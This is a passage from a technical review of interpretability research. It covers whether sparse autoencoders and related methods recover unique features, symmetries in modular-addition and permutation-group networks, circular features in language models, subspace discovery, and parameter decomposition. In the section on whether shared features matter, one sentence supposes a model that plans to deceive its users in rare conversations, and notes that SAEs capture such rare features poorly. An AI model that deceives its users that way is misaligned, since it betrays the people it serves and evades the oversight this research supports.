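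The second row is encouraging for interpretability, because features that are usually absent are far from Gaussian. An equal mixture of 100 such features would have an excess kurtosis of only 0.07, so a feature's own direction should be easy to distinguish from such a mixture. But features of real text are rarely independent, and standard ICA finds at most as many sources as there are dimensions.

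### Symmetries of the data

The Gaussian failure is an example of the symmetry principle applied to the data. *Beyond ICA* (Wu, 2026) develops this idea for hidden variables that form a mixture of Gaussian clusters and then pass through a piecewise-affine function, the kind that a ReLU network computes. The main condition is that the identity is the only affine map (a linear map plus a shift) that turns the mixture into itself.

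If three round clusters of the same width sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle and each contains a third of the data, turning the triangle by 120 degrees leaves the mixture unchanged. If they instead contain 50%, 30% and 20% of the data, a symmetry has to keep each cluster in place, so the only symmetry is the identity.

Given this condition and some weaker ones, Wu proves that two models producing the same distribution of outputs have the same function, up to one affine change of the hidden coordinates. Affine changes include every rotation, so Wu needs further conditions to recover individual axes, including that the coordinates are independent within each cluster. The theorem also requires the hidden and observed spaces to have the same number of dimensions, which excludes superposition. Wu does not test it on language models.

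In one of Wu's numerical examples, the number of samples needed to tell the true function from a rival grew from 29 to 29,211 as the data came closer to having a symmetry. So data with no exact symmetry can still look ambiguous when the sample is limited.

### Dictionaries with more features than dimensions

Assuming sparsity instead of independence can also fix the directions, even when there are more features than dimensions. Suppose each activation vector is y = Aa, where the columns of A are feature directions and the code a lists how strongly each feature is present. The code is k-sparse if at most k of its entries are nonzero. We want to recover A and the codes from the activations alone.

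The key requirement is the spark condition, which holds if A never maps two different k-sparse codes to the same vector. Two such codes differ in at most 2k entries, so the condition is equivalent to every 2k columns of A being linearly independent. The vectors must therefore have at least 2k dimensions.

The pentagon in *Toy Models of Superposition* represents five features in two dimensions. It meets the condition for k = 1, since no two of its directions lie on the same line, but fails for k = 2. Each direction has a neighbour 72 degrees away on either side, and adding the two neighbours at strength 1 gives a vector along the direction between them with length 2 cos 72° ≈ 0.618. Even someone who knows the dictionary can't tell from this vector whether two features are active at strength 1 or one is active at strength 0.618.

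Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that the spark condition is enough to determine the dictionary too, given suitable samples. Any dictionary of the same size that reproduces every sample exactly with k-sparse codes must match the original, apart from the order and scale of its columns. They don't assume that this second dictionary satisfies the spark condition.

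In one version of the theorem, k + 1 random samples for every possible combination of k features are enough. With 16 features and k = 3, there are 560 combinations, so 2,240 samples suffice. With 16,384 features and k = 64, typical numbers for a small SAE, the same formula gives about 10¹⁸² samples. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but no dataset of language-model activations will ever be large enough for this guarantee to apply.

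A later uniqueness theorem, in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025), doesn't assume a known number of features. It identifies the smallest set that works, provided the codes are sparse and the features are nearly perpendicular. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) shows that if a network has enough neurons, minimising the usual prediction loss determines its hidden variables only up to an arbitrary linear map. Sparsity together with the spark condition can then determine the individual variables. With too few neurons, minimising the loss generally doesn't determine the variables even up to a linear map.

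### Do language-model activations meet the conditions?

Hillar and Sommer's theorem may not apply to trained SAEs, because it assumes exact reconstruction. The GPT-2 SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained with 64 active features captured only about 89% of the variance. The rest could be noise, rarer features, or structure that no sparse dictionary can describe. Even with perfectly sparse data, the features that minimise an SAE's loss may not be the true ones. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true features are the only solution in the limit where at most one feature is active at a time. Outside that limit, an SAE can shrink some features or lose them altogether.

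The spark condition could fail locally if many related features share a small subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with artificial data. They placed 80 features in general position in 32 dimensions and put another 20 in a single plane, where any three directions are linearly dependent. Each sample was the sum of eight features. SAEs trained from different seeds found the 80 almost every time, but a feature from the plane reappeared in another run only about 25% of the time.

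Finally, the samples have to cover enough combinations of features. If two features always occur together, no method can separate them using activations alone. Text often comes close to this, such as when a specific feature is active only when a more general one is.

### How closely SAEs agree

The order of features in an SAE is arbitrary, so researchers have to pair up the features of two SAEs before comparing them. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Paulo and Belrose ran it once on the directions that detect features and once on the directions that features write. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner both times and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) used only the written directions and averaged the similarity over all pairs.

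| | Model | Dictionary size | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | Shared features | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Shared features | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Average chance that a feature reappears | 75% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | Average similarity | 0.80 |

The last row looks much better than the second, although both are for the same model. As with the GPT-2 result, a looser measure and a smaller dictionary could explain much of the gap. Song and colleagues also chose each SAE's settings to maximise agreement, so 0.80 is close to a best case. It is still far above chance, because in this model's 768 dimensions, a random direction's best match among 16,384 others would have a similarity of only about 0.15. Features with similar directions also had similar meanings. When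 a language model rated how well the descriptions of paired features matched, the most similar pairs averaged 8.3 out of 10 and the least similar averaged 1.7.

Two SAEs with exactly the same dictionary can activate different features for the same input, as in the pentagon. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove this in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. In their tests on Pythia-160M, standard TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest activations, had an average similarity of 0.81 between runs. But for a typical input, only about 40% of the features active in either SAE were active in both. This matters for feature labels because researchers usually write them by looking at when a feature is active.

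Some reports of agreement may be partly due to a shared random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a popular public collection, started from the same seed. They think this probably contributed to another team's good results when it used the collection to match features between layers.

### Why SAEs disagree

Two SAEs can differ even when the best decomposition is well defined. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) proves that the dictionaries of two SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge if the SAEs have the same training objective, the samples represent the same distribution, training finds the best solution, and that solution is unique. If any of these conditions fails, the dictionaries can differ.

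| Cause | What would remove it | Is the best answer undefined? |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | More data | No |
| Local optima | Better training | No |
| Different dictionary sizes | Comparing SAEs of one size | No, but each size may have its own answer |
| A symmetry of the data and the score | A new criterion | Yes |

An SAE trained on too little data can learn features that more data would change. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features with a close match rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was nearly as good at the smaller sizes, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the features have settled.

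Two of the paper's three examples of matched pairs have the same position in both dictionaries, which suggests that the SAEs started from the same weights. If so, agreement between different seeds could be lower than these percentages. The paper also says that the number of training steps was fixed and that each activation was used only once, which is impossible at a constant batch size, so part of the improvement may come from longer training.

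More data doesn't seem to remove all the disagreement between runs. Gerasimov and colleagues called a feature unstable if it reappeared in at most 5% of other runs. As they increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between training runs to the SAE's loss function, which has many local optima, so training can settle in different places depending on where it starts. Their experiments don't separate this explanation from a true symmetry. Nelson and colleagues come closer to separating the two, because they created data from a known dictionary of 4,096 features in 768 dimensions. They modified the standard SAE to allow negative activations, penalize overlap between features that were active together, and refine the encoder's code in five steps instead of computing it in one.

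| | Similarity between dictionaries | Overlap of active features | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, standard | 0.61 | 11% | 0.447 |
| Artificial data, all three changes | 0.999 | 99.7% | 0.001 |
| Pythia-160M, standard | 0.81 | 40% | 0.166 |
| Pythia-160M, all three changes | 0.80 | 38% | 0.148 |

A stable solution existed for the artificial data, but the standard SAE did not find it. The comparison is a little unfair to the standard SAE, because the artificial features could be negative and it needs two dictionary entries to represent both signs. On Pythia, the full set of changes improved reconstruction but slightly reduced agreement. Allowing negative activations without the other changes worked better, raising the similarity to 0.87 and the overlap to 63%.

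Nelson and colleagues conclude that optimisation is the main remaining obstacle on real activations. They may be right, but the artificial data was generated from a sparse dictionary, and Pythia's activations may not have a unique sparse dictionary. Comparing training losses would help a little, because if two runs end with different losses, at least one has missed the best solution. Equal losses, however, could result from a symmetry or from two local optima that happen to be equally good.

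**Dictionary size.** In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue that SAE features are neither complete nor atomic, where atomic means that we cannot split them further. They define canonical units as unique, complete and atomic, so their argument challenges the hope some researchers had that a large enough SAE would find a network's true features.

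One test of completeness was to move features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some of these features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing something. For example, a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 features had 657 with no close match in an SAE with 768, including one for "make sure".

To test whether features were atomic, they trained a second SAE on the first SAE's dictionary directions. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". When a language model was given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, it picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. But the parts explained only about 55% of the variance in the original directions, so they may leave out something that many features contain. Being able to split "Einstein" also doesn't show whether the network ever uses the parts separately.

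Leask and colleagues use coloured shapes to explain the merging. With three colours and three shapes, a small SAE can learn six features and use two for each input, such as "blue" and "square". A larger SAE can learn all nine combinations and use only one for each input. Sparsity favours the larger dictionary, even though "blue square" combines two more basic concepts.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves a theorem that seems to rule this out. The theorem assumes that activations come from a sparse dictionary with at most K features active at a time, that every combination of K features occurs, and that their strengths vary freely. Under these assumptions, no dictionary can reproduce the activations exactly using fewer features per input, and any smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many.

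The coloured shapes are an exception because they break the assumptions. If blue and square always appear at equal strength, their sum always lies along one direction, and a single "blue square" feature can represent it. But if an object can be slightly blue and very square, the sums fill a plane, which a single direction can't represent. So whether sparsity separates two concepts depends on how their strengths vary in the data.

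The theorem also allows alternative dictionaries with more features than the true one. Song and colleagues found this in artificial data with 80 true features. SAEs with room for 160 features matched the true ones with a similarity of 0.95 but matched each other at only 0.77, because different runs used the spare capacity differently. SAEs that were far too small also disagreed with each other. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so we can't choose the right size in advance. Paulo and Belrose found that larger SAEs shared a smaller fraction of their features, so increasing the size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem.

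The best evidence for a true ambiguity is that unstable features repeatedly occupy the same region of activation space but with different axes. The artificial plane of 20 features shows that crowding into a small subspace is enough to produce this pattern. But even there the data weren't fully symmetric. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered the original directions from samples in which only one unstable feature was active, so the data contained some information that SAE training had failed to use. They accept that their results don't show that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way. An exact symmetry is more plausible for features that form a circle, such as the days of the week.

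The choice of SAE also affects stability, but studies disagree about which design is more stable. At similar sparsity on GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 0.3% of features were unstable in the older ReLU SAEs and 9.8% in TopK SAEs, which reconstructed activations better. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs more stable. Song and colleagues found the reverse on Pythia-160M, where many of the ReLU SAE's features were rarely active and lowered its average stability. If changing the SAE can remove most of the instability, a symmetry of the activations can't be its only cause.

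### Are the shared features the important ones?

Defenders of SAEs can accept that no run finds a complete and unique list of features, but they argue that the most important ones recur across runs. Peng and colleagues predict this from their theory, in which an SAE too small for the full dictionary should still learn the most common true features, and larger SAEs should keep those and add rarer ones.

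They tested the prediction on two large embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in SAEs of size 4,096 had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072. Some broad features disappeared in larger SAEs and returned in still larger ones, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence against the idea that larger SAEs keep splitting concepts into smaller pieces, though it is less direct evidence about the residual stream of a model that generates text. It also doesn't prove that the true features exist, because features could recur for other reasons, such as a bias that all the SAEs share.

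Other studies support the link between stability and importance. In the Pythia SAEs of Song and colleagues, the average similarity between paired features rose from 0.51 for the rarest to 0.96 for the most common. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features tended to respond to superficial patterns. Substrings were mentioned in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features. When the team trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, most of the stable features vanished, but many features still received good automatic descriptions. Stability can therefore provide information about a trained network that a good description may not.

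A feature that recurs may still depend on the choice of text. Peng and colleagues also trained SAEs on five different collections of text and found that any two SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their features. Principal component analysis did much worse, with most pairs sharing no features and none sharing more than 15%. Still, the incomplete overlap between SAEs means that a large part of each dictionary reflects the text as well as the network.

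The defence is weakest for safety work, where the important features may be rare. A model might plan to deceive its users in only a tiny fraction of conversations. A feature for this planning would contribute little to average reconstruction, and SAEs reproduce rare features least reliably. Song and colleagues list the consistency of rare but potentially critical features as an open problem.

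## What if the feature itself has a rotational symmetry?

When a feature is a single direction, a decomposition method has a right answer to find. Other features span a plane or a larger subspace, and no direction inside it means anything on its own. For example, we can describe the position of a clock hand with a horizontal and a vertical coordinate, but neither coordinate represents a separate part of the time, and rotated axes describe the hand just as well.

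### The planes in modular addition

The best-studied case is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. With modulus 23, for example, 20 + 5 = 2. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons on every pair of numbers modulo 23. After training, each neuron's input weights followed a wave. Its weight for the number j was proportional to

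cos(2πkj/23 + φ) = cos φ · cos(2πkj/23) − sin φ · sin(2πkj/23)

The frequency k is the number of complete waves across the 23 numbers, and the phase φ sets where the wave starts. The right-hand side shows that all waves of one frequency lie in the plane spanned by a cosine and a sine of that frequency. The phase determines a neuron's direction in that plane.

A symmetry of the task determines these planes. If we add 1 to the first number and subtract 1 from the second, the sum stays the same. This shift moves every wave of frequency k along by k/23 of a full turn, so it maps the plane to itself but moves every direction in it. The 23 dimensions of possible input weights divide into 11 such planes and a line of constant weights. This is the only way to divide them into pieces that every shift maps to themselves and that contain no smaller such pieces. The cosine and sine axes within each plane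 are a convention, and numbering the inputs from 1 instead of 0 would give a different pair.

A neuron still has to have some phase, because it has one definite weight for each number. To see how the network copes, write x, y and z for 2πk/23 times the two inputs a and b and a possible answer c. The neuron receives

cos(x + φ) + cos(y + φ) = 2 cos((x − y)/2) cos((x + y)/2 + φ)

In their analysis, He and colleagues square this sum instead of applying ReLU. The square of the last cosine is ½ + ½ cos(x + y + 2φ), which contains the sum we want but also the neuron's phase. Training gives the neuron's output weights the phase 2φ, so its contribution to the score for c includes the product

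cos(x + y + 2φ) cos(z + 2φ) = ½ cos(x + y − z) + ½ cos(x + y + z + 4φ)

The first term on the right does not contain the phase, and it is largest when c is the correct answer. The terms that contain the phase cancel if neurons of the same frequency have suitably different phases. With squared activations, three equally strong neurons at 0°, 60° and 120° are enough. Phases of 20°, 80° and 140° also work, and the two sets of neurons compute exactly the same function.

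Squaring is a reasonable stand-in for ReLU here. The trained network still got every answer right when the researchers replaced ReLU with a square or an absolute value. With a cube, its accuracy fell to 4%, which is about chance.

In the trained network, the phases spread almost evenly around the circle. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies, and the frequency that comes to dominate usually began with a large magnitude and well-aligned phases. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later proved that every phase is equally likely for a simplified version of training. The statement "this neuron has a phase of 40 degrees" can be true and precise for one network, because the activation function singles out its neurons, but the value depends on the random starting weights, and another run would produce other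 phases.

Even the frequency depends partly on how the numbers are labelled. Multiplying every number by 2, modulo 23, leaves the task the same but turns a wave of frequency 1 into a wave of frequency 2. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of relabelling to show that neurons with different frequencies, from different architectures, do essentially the same thing.

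They also show that a network needs only a few of the available planes. For modulus 113, their theorem implies that four frequencies chosen at random from the 56 have at least a 50% chance of making every correct answer outscore all the wrong ones by a tenth of its own score. The task therefore determines which planes are available, but not which ones a network will use.

### The general rule, with three runners

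A group is a set of transformations that we can combine and undo. The cyclic shifts of 23 numbers form a group, and so do the six ways of reordering three objects, called S₃. A representation assigns a matrix to each transformation, so that combining two transformations corresponds to multiplying their matrices. It is irreducible if there is no smaller nonzero subspace that all the matrices map to itself.

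Imagine a race between runners A, B and C. There are six possible finishing orders, so a list with one number for each order is a vector in six dimensions. Renaming the runners rearranges the six entries, and this action is called the regular representation of S₃. Here are five such vectors:

| Finishing order | ABC | BCA | CAB | ACB | CBA | BAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
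| Sign | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| A first | 2 | −1 | −1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| A second | −1 | −1 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| A third | −1 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |

Every renaming leaves the constant vector unchanged and either keeps or reverses the sign vector, so each of these vectors spans a one-dimensional piece that is fully determined. The other four dimensions form a block that is also determined, because it contains everything perpendicular to the first two pieces.

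A problem arises when we try to divide the block. The vectors for "A first", "B first" and "C first" add up to zero, so they span a plane. Renaming the runners only permutes these vectors, so it maps the plane to itself. The vectors for third place span another such plane, and the two planes together fill the block.

But we could just as well have used second and third place. We could also award points, such as three for a win and one for second place, and record each runner's points. Every points scheme gives a plane that the renamings preserve, unless all three places earn the same points. Two schemes give the same plane only if we can turn one into the other by rescaling the points and adding a constant. So the block splits into two planes in infinitely many ways. This is still true if we require the two planes to be perpendicular, because each of these planes has a perpendicular partner.

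If a network has to combine two reorderings, the task has a second symmetry, which reorders the places instead of renaming the runners. This symmetry mixes the planes, so a division that respects both symmetries cannot split the four-dimensional block, which is therefore the smallest unit that the task supports.

The same thing happens in every finite group. An irreducible representation of dimension d fills a block of d² dimensions (allowing complex numbers), so the blocks for S₃ have 1² + 1² + 2² = 6 dimensions in total. The list of irreducible types is unique, but for d greater than 1 the subspaces are not. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, write that any representation decomposes "uniquely" into irreducible ones, which is correct if it refers to the list of types.

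Training does lead neurons to particular directions inside a block. He and colleagues prove that each neuron in their simplified model settles on one irreducible representation (and its complex conjugate, where that differs), with coefficient matrices of rank one. In the race example, a neuron therefore combines one weighting of the runners with one points scheme, whereas a general vector in the block needs two such combinations. Rotating the weightings and schemes consistently in all three sets of weights doesn't change the quantity that training increases, so the starting weights determine which combination a neuron ends up with.

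### Two readings of the same networks

Researchers have disagreed about how to describe networks that learn to combine reorderings. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks on several groups and examined one in detail, for the 120 ways of shuffling five cards (the group S₅). They concluded that the network turns each shuffle into a matrix from an irreducible representation ρ, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with the matrix of every possible answer. The comparison uses the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries:

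score for c = trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)

The trace is largest when c is the correct answer, because the product is then the identity matrix.

They had substantial evidence. The weights that read in the shuffles could have used 120 dimensions but used only 17, which matched the total of 1 dimension for one representation plus 4² = 16 for another. Two directions, one for each representation, explained 84.8% of the variation in the output scores. Removing the part of the hidden layer that carried the larger product matrix raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing.

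Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and came to a different conclusion. They noticed that most neurons had only a few distinct input values. For example, a neuron might have the same value for every shuffle that moves card 5 to place 2. These shuffles form a coset of the shuffles that leave one particular card in place.

In one of their examples, the first shuffle moves card 5 to some place j, and the second moves the card in some place k to place 1. The neuron assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five possible k, and the same values with opposite signs to the five possible j. The two values sum to zero exactly when j = k, which is when the combined shuffle moves card 5 to place 1. With enough neurons for different cards and places, the network can compute the whole combined shuffle. The particular values are arbitrary,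 since any five different numbers would also cancel only when j = k.

Much of the evidence fits both readings:

| Observation | Expected from matrix multiplication? | Expected from cosets? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights occupy a few representation blocks | Yes | Yes |
| Output scores follow the trace | Yes | Yes |
| Neurons have equal values across a coset | No | Yes |
| Loss falls when an absolute value replaces ReLU | No | Yes |

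The second row holds for cosets because a network that counts the cosets two shuffles share produces scores that correlate with the trace. The third row does distinguish the readings. Across 228 networks, over 99% of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, usually by a factor of more than a million. The matrix account describes which subspace the neurons occupy but doesn't explain why they take these special positions in it.

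The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. Stander and colleagues reasoned that a neuron needs to detect whether its input is zero, which an absolute value does better than ReLU. Replacing ReLU with an absolute value did reduce the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, but it also reduced the loss in the modular addition network. Since 23 is prime, the group of integers modulo 23 has no cosets apart from single numbers and the whole set, so this kind of improvement doesn't require cosets.

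The coset evidence is also compatible with the matrices being present. Stander and colleagues found no sign that the hidden layer multiplies matrices, whereas Chughtai and colleagues could extract the product matrices from it almost perfectly. Both findings make sense if we think of cosets and matrices as two bases for one space. For five cards, the 25 facts of the form "card i is in place j" determine the 4-by-4 matrix of the main representation through a linear map. A hidden layer that encodes these facts therefore also contains the matrix, even if no step of the computation multiplies matrices.

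Wu and colleagues combined the two accounts. They found that each neuron belongs to one irreducible representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had reported, but that its weights also use a finite set of vectors that the group merely permutes. For five cards, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each card. If b and b′ are two vectors from the set, the weights of a neuron for inputs x and y and answer z are

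bᵀρ(x)a, −aᵀρ(y)b′ and −bᵀρ(z)b′

The vectors b and b′ account for the cosets, and the vector a supplies the arbitrary values, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the example. Wu and colleagues prove that, for certain representations, the correct answer gets the highest score for any choice of a. ReLU networks thus single out special vectors in a block, while nothing in the smoother, squared version favors those vectors. Even in ReLU networks, part of each neuron remains arbitrary.

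They tested the explanation by turning it into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy without trying every input. For 45% of the S₅ networks, the program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy, and it ran three times as fast as a complete check. The earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee on their own. For the other networks, we can't tell from this test whether the explanation is incomplete or the bound is loose.

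McCracken and colleagues extended the coset interpretation to modular addition. With modulus 66, a neuron of frequency 11 responds identically to numbers that are 6 apart, which form true cosets. With modulus 67, a step of 6 takes the wave through 66/67 of a full turn, so the responses are only nearly equal. McCracken and colleagues call a run of such numbers an approximate coset and prove that single-frequency ReLU neurons in the first layer are active only on these sets. This follows almost directly from the fact that a cosine is positive on one continuous half of its circle. Their finding that single-frequency neurons appear in such different architectures is more informative.

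### Circles and curves in language models

Language models also have circular features. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped related SAE features and found planes in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B where the days of the week, or the months of the year, lie around a circle. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to answer questions like "What day is two days after Monday?" Changing the part of the activations that lay on the circle changed the models' answers accordingly.

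Later work has found more complicated shapes, which researchers call representation manifolds. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, which combines several circles with a straight line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. The model represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position along a curve, and individual sparse features respond to different stretches of the curve.

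Independent component analysis cannot find axes for points spread evenly around a circle. Their excess kurtosis is −1.5 in every direction, so the data are far from Gaussian but have no preferred axis. The two coordinates also aren't independent, since knowing one determines the other up to sign.

An SAE has a different problem, because it has to cover the circle with separate directions. Suppose it spaces n directions evenly and uses only the nearest one for each point. The average error, as a share of the squared length, is then ½ − (n/4π) sin(2π/n):

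| Directions | Error |
|---|---|
| 4 | 18% |
| 8 | 5% |
| 16 | 1.3% |
| 32 | 0.3% |

The number of directions an SAE uses to represent the circle depends on how many dictionary entries it has available, and rotating the whole set by any angle doesn't change the error. If the SAE can use two directions at once, three directions 120 degrees apart reproduce every point exactly, and their angles are just as arbitrary. A researcher counting features could therefore get 3 or 32 for the same circle.

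Days and months are less ambiguous because they occupy separate points. An SAE with one feature for each month would reproduce the twelve points exactly. Shifting every month by one only reorders the features in this dictionary, so the symmetry creates no ambiguity.

The ambiguity returns if the SAE has only four features for the months. If only one feature can be active at a time, the SAE does best by assigning three neighbouring months to each. If the months are evenly spaced and equally common, there are three equally good ways to do this. One SAE might learn a feature for December to February, which a researcher would label "winter". Another might learn one for January to March, which would look like the first quarter of the financial year. Both labels sound meaningful, but chance during training would determine which feature the SAE learned.

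Uneven data can settle the matter. If December appears twice as often as any other month, the total error is lowest when December is in the middle of its group:

| Group containing December | Total error |
|---|---|
| October to December | 2.18 |
| November to January | 2.00 |
| December to February | 2.18 |

The best dictionary is now unique. But if July were the most common month in the text instead, a different grouping would be best, even if the network used its circle in exactly the same way. The best grouping depends on how often each month appears in the text, so we can't treat the boundaries between groups as a fact about the network's computation. Similarly, a circle slightly flattened into an ellipse has a determined longest axis, but that axis need not mean anything.

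### Looking for subspaces

If the plane is determined but its axes are not, a method could return the plane itself. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2026) proposes neighbor distance minimization (NDM), which divides the whole activation space into perpendicular subspaces without labels.

The method relies on many features being mutually exclusive. If the previous word is "the", it isn't any other word, and a date can't fall on both Monday and Tuesday. A network can superpose a group of such features in one subspace because no two of them occur at once. Features from different groups can occur together, so keeping the groups perpendicular prevents them from interfering with each other.

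Suppose one group of three features lies in a horizontal plane, another group of two lies on a vertical line, and each activation is a sum of one feature from each group. If we project the activations onto the horizontal plane, every point falls on one of three lines, so it has close neighbours. If we project them onto a plane that mixes the two groups, the points spread over the whole plane. With 10,000 points, neighbours are typically about 1/10,000 apart on a line of length 1, but about 1/100 apart in a unit square.

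NDM therefore rotates the activations by an orthogonal matrix R, cuts the new coordinates into blocks, and finds each point's nearest neighbour within each block. It then adjusts R to make these distances as small as possible:

minimise the average over points n of Σₛ distance(point n in block s, its nearest neighbour in block s)

Rotating the axes inside a block changes none of these distances, so the score can't identify individual axes within a block. This is appropriate if the block contains a circle. Rotations that mix blocks usually change the score, unless the data are also symmetric under them.

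NDM also has to set the size of each block. It starts with many small blocks and regularly estimates the mutual information between them, which measures how much can be learned about one block from another. When the mutual information between two blocks exceeds a threshold, NDM merges them and continues training. Huang and Hahn interpret the procedure as a search for subspaces that are as independent as possible, which makes it similar to ICA but with subspaces in place of single directions.

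They first tested NDM on toy models whose features they knew. One model stored two groups of 20 features in 12 dimensions, and NDM correctly divided the space into two six-dimensional blocks, one for each group. With 160 or 400 features, the division was nearly correct, but training sometimes got stuck with a block that mixed two groups.

For GPT-2 Small, they used five pieces of information whose role earlier research had established, such as the identity of the previous token. They replaced the contents of one block at a time with those from a different input and measured the effect on the output. If one block holds the information, nearly all of the effect should come from that block. They measured how concentrated the effect was with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all blocks matter equally and close to 1 when only one does. Every method used the same block sizes.

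| How the space was divided | Average concentration |
|---|---|
| NDM | 0.71 |
| Clusters of SAE features | 0.56 |
| Principal components, largest variance in the smallest block | 0.38 |
| Principal components, smallest variance in the smallest block | 0.32 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |
| Original coordinates | 0.21 |

The original coordinates of the residual stream did no better than random ones, as we would expect if most of the stream has no privileged basis. NDM did much better, though its lead is probably somewhat inflated because Huang and Hahn chose its settings using the same tests. Before any adjustment for block size or variance, clusters of SAE features concentrated the effect more than NDM did on two of the five tests.

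Many of the blocks were also easy to interpret. In one layer, separate blocks held the current token, the previous token, the position in the text and the general topic. The blocks' meanings stayed mostly the same across inputs, whereas an SAE activates a different set of features for each input.

Huang and Hahn tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on prompts that contradict facts it learned in training, such as a statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. When the model has to name the prize again, it can repeat the prompt or recall that Planck was a physicist. It normally repeated the prompt about 60% of the time. Huang and Hahn replaced the contents of one 256-dimensional block with its contents from a prompt about an invented person, for whom there was nothing to recall. The model then repeated the prompt every time. A different block, with 64 dimensions, affected only copying from the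 prompt. Gemma 2 2B also had blocks that mainly affected either copying or recall, but nobody has worked out the full circuits for this task, so the evidence is less direct than for GPT-2.

NDM's main limitation for circular features is the size of its blocks. In the language models, it started with blocks of at least 32 dimensions and only merged them, so it could not isolate a two-dimensional circle of weekdays. The circle would share its block with at least 30 other dimensions, and the score would not indicate which plane inside the block contained it. Smaller starting blocks might help, but some of the smallest blocks already had no clear interpretation. The method also assumes that meaningful subspaces are perpendicular, which may not be true in a network with too few dimensions for its features. In a toy model with four groups of features and only ten dimensions, two of the groups overlapped.

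## What do parameter decomposition methods return on symmetric toy models?

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into parts, whereas NDM splits the space of activations that those weights produce. Researchers first tried parameter decomposition on toy models whose structure they knew. One of these models has a perfect rotational symmetry, which makes it a good test of what the method can determine.

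### From APD to VPD

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. APD treats all of a network's weights as one vector and writes it as a sum of components, only a few of which should be necessary on any one input. A component can span neurons in several layers, so a fact such as "the sky is blue" could be one component even if the network stores it in many places.

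APD took a lot of compute because each component was as large as the whole network. Users also had to choose in advance how many components an input should need, and the results were very sensitive to that number. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) proposed SPD, which takes less compute and is more stable. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) developed SPD into adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) and used it on a whole language model.

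| | APD | SPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building block | A vector as long as all the weights | A rank-one matrix | A rank-one matrix |
| Parts must add up to the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a small remainder |
| How it keeps few parts per input | Keeps the k parts with the largest estimated effect | Penalises a learned importance score | Penalises a learned importance score |
| How it removes the other parts | All at once | By random amounts | By random amounts and by the most damaging amounts it can find |
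| How it keeps parts simple | Penalises the singular values of their matrices | Rank one by design | Rank one by design, plus a penalty on frequent use |

SPD and VPD write each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

A subcomponent takes the dot product of the incoming vector with its read direction v and writes the result along u. For every input, a small trained network predicts the importance g of each subcomponent, from 0 to 1. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

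m = g + (1 − g)r

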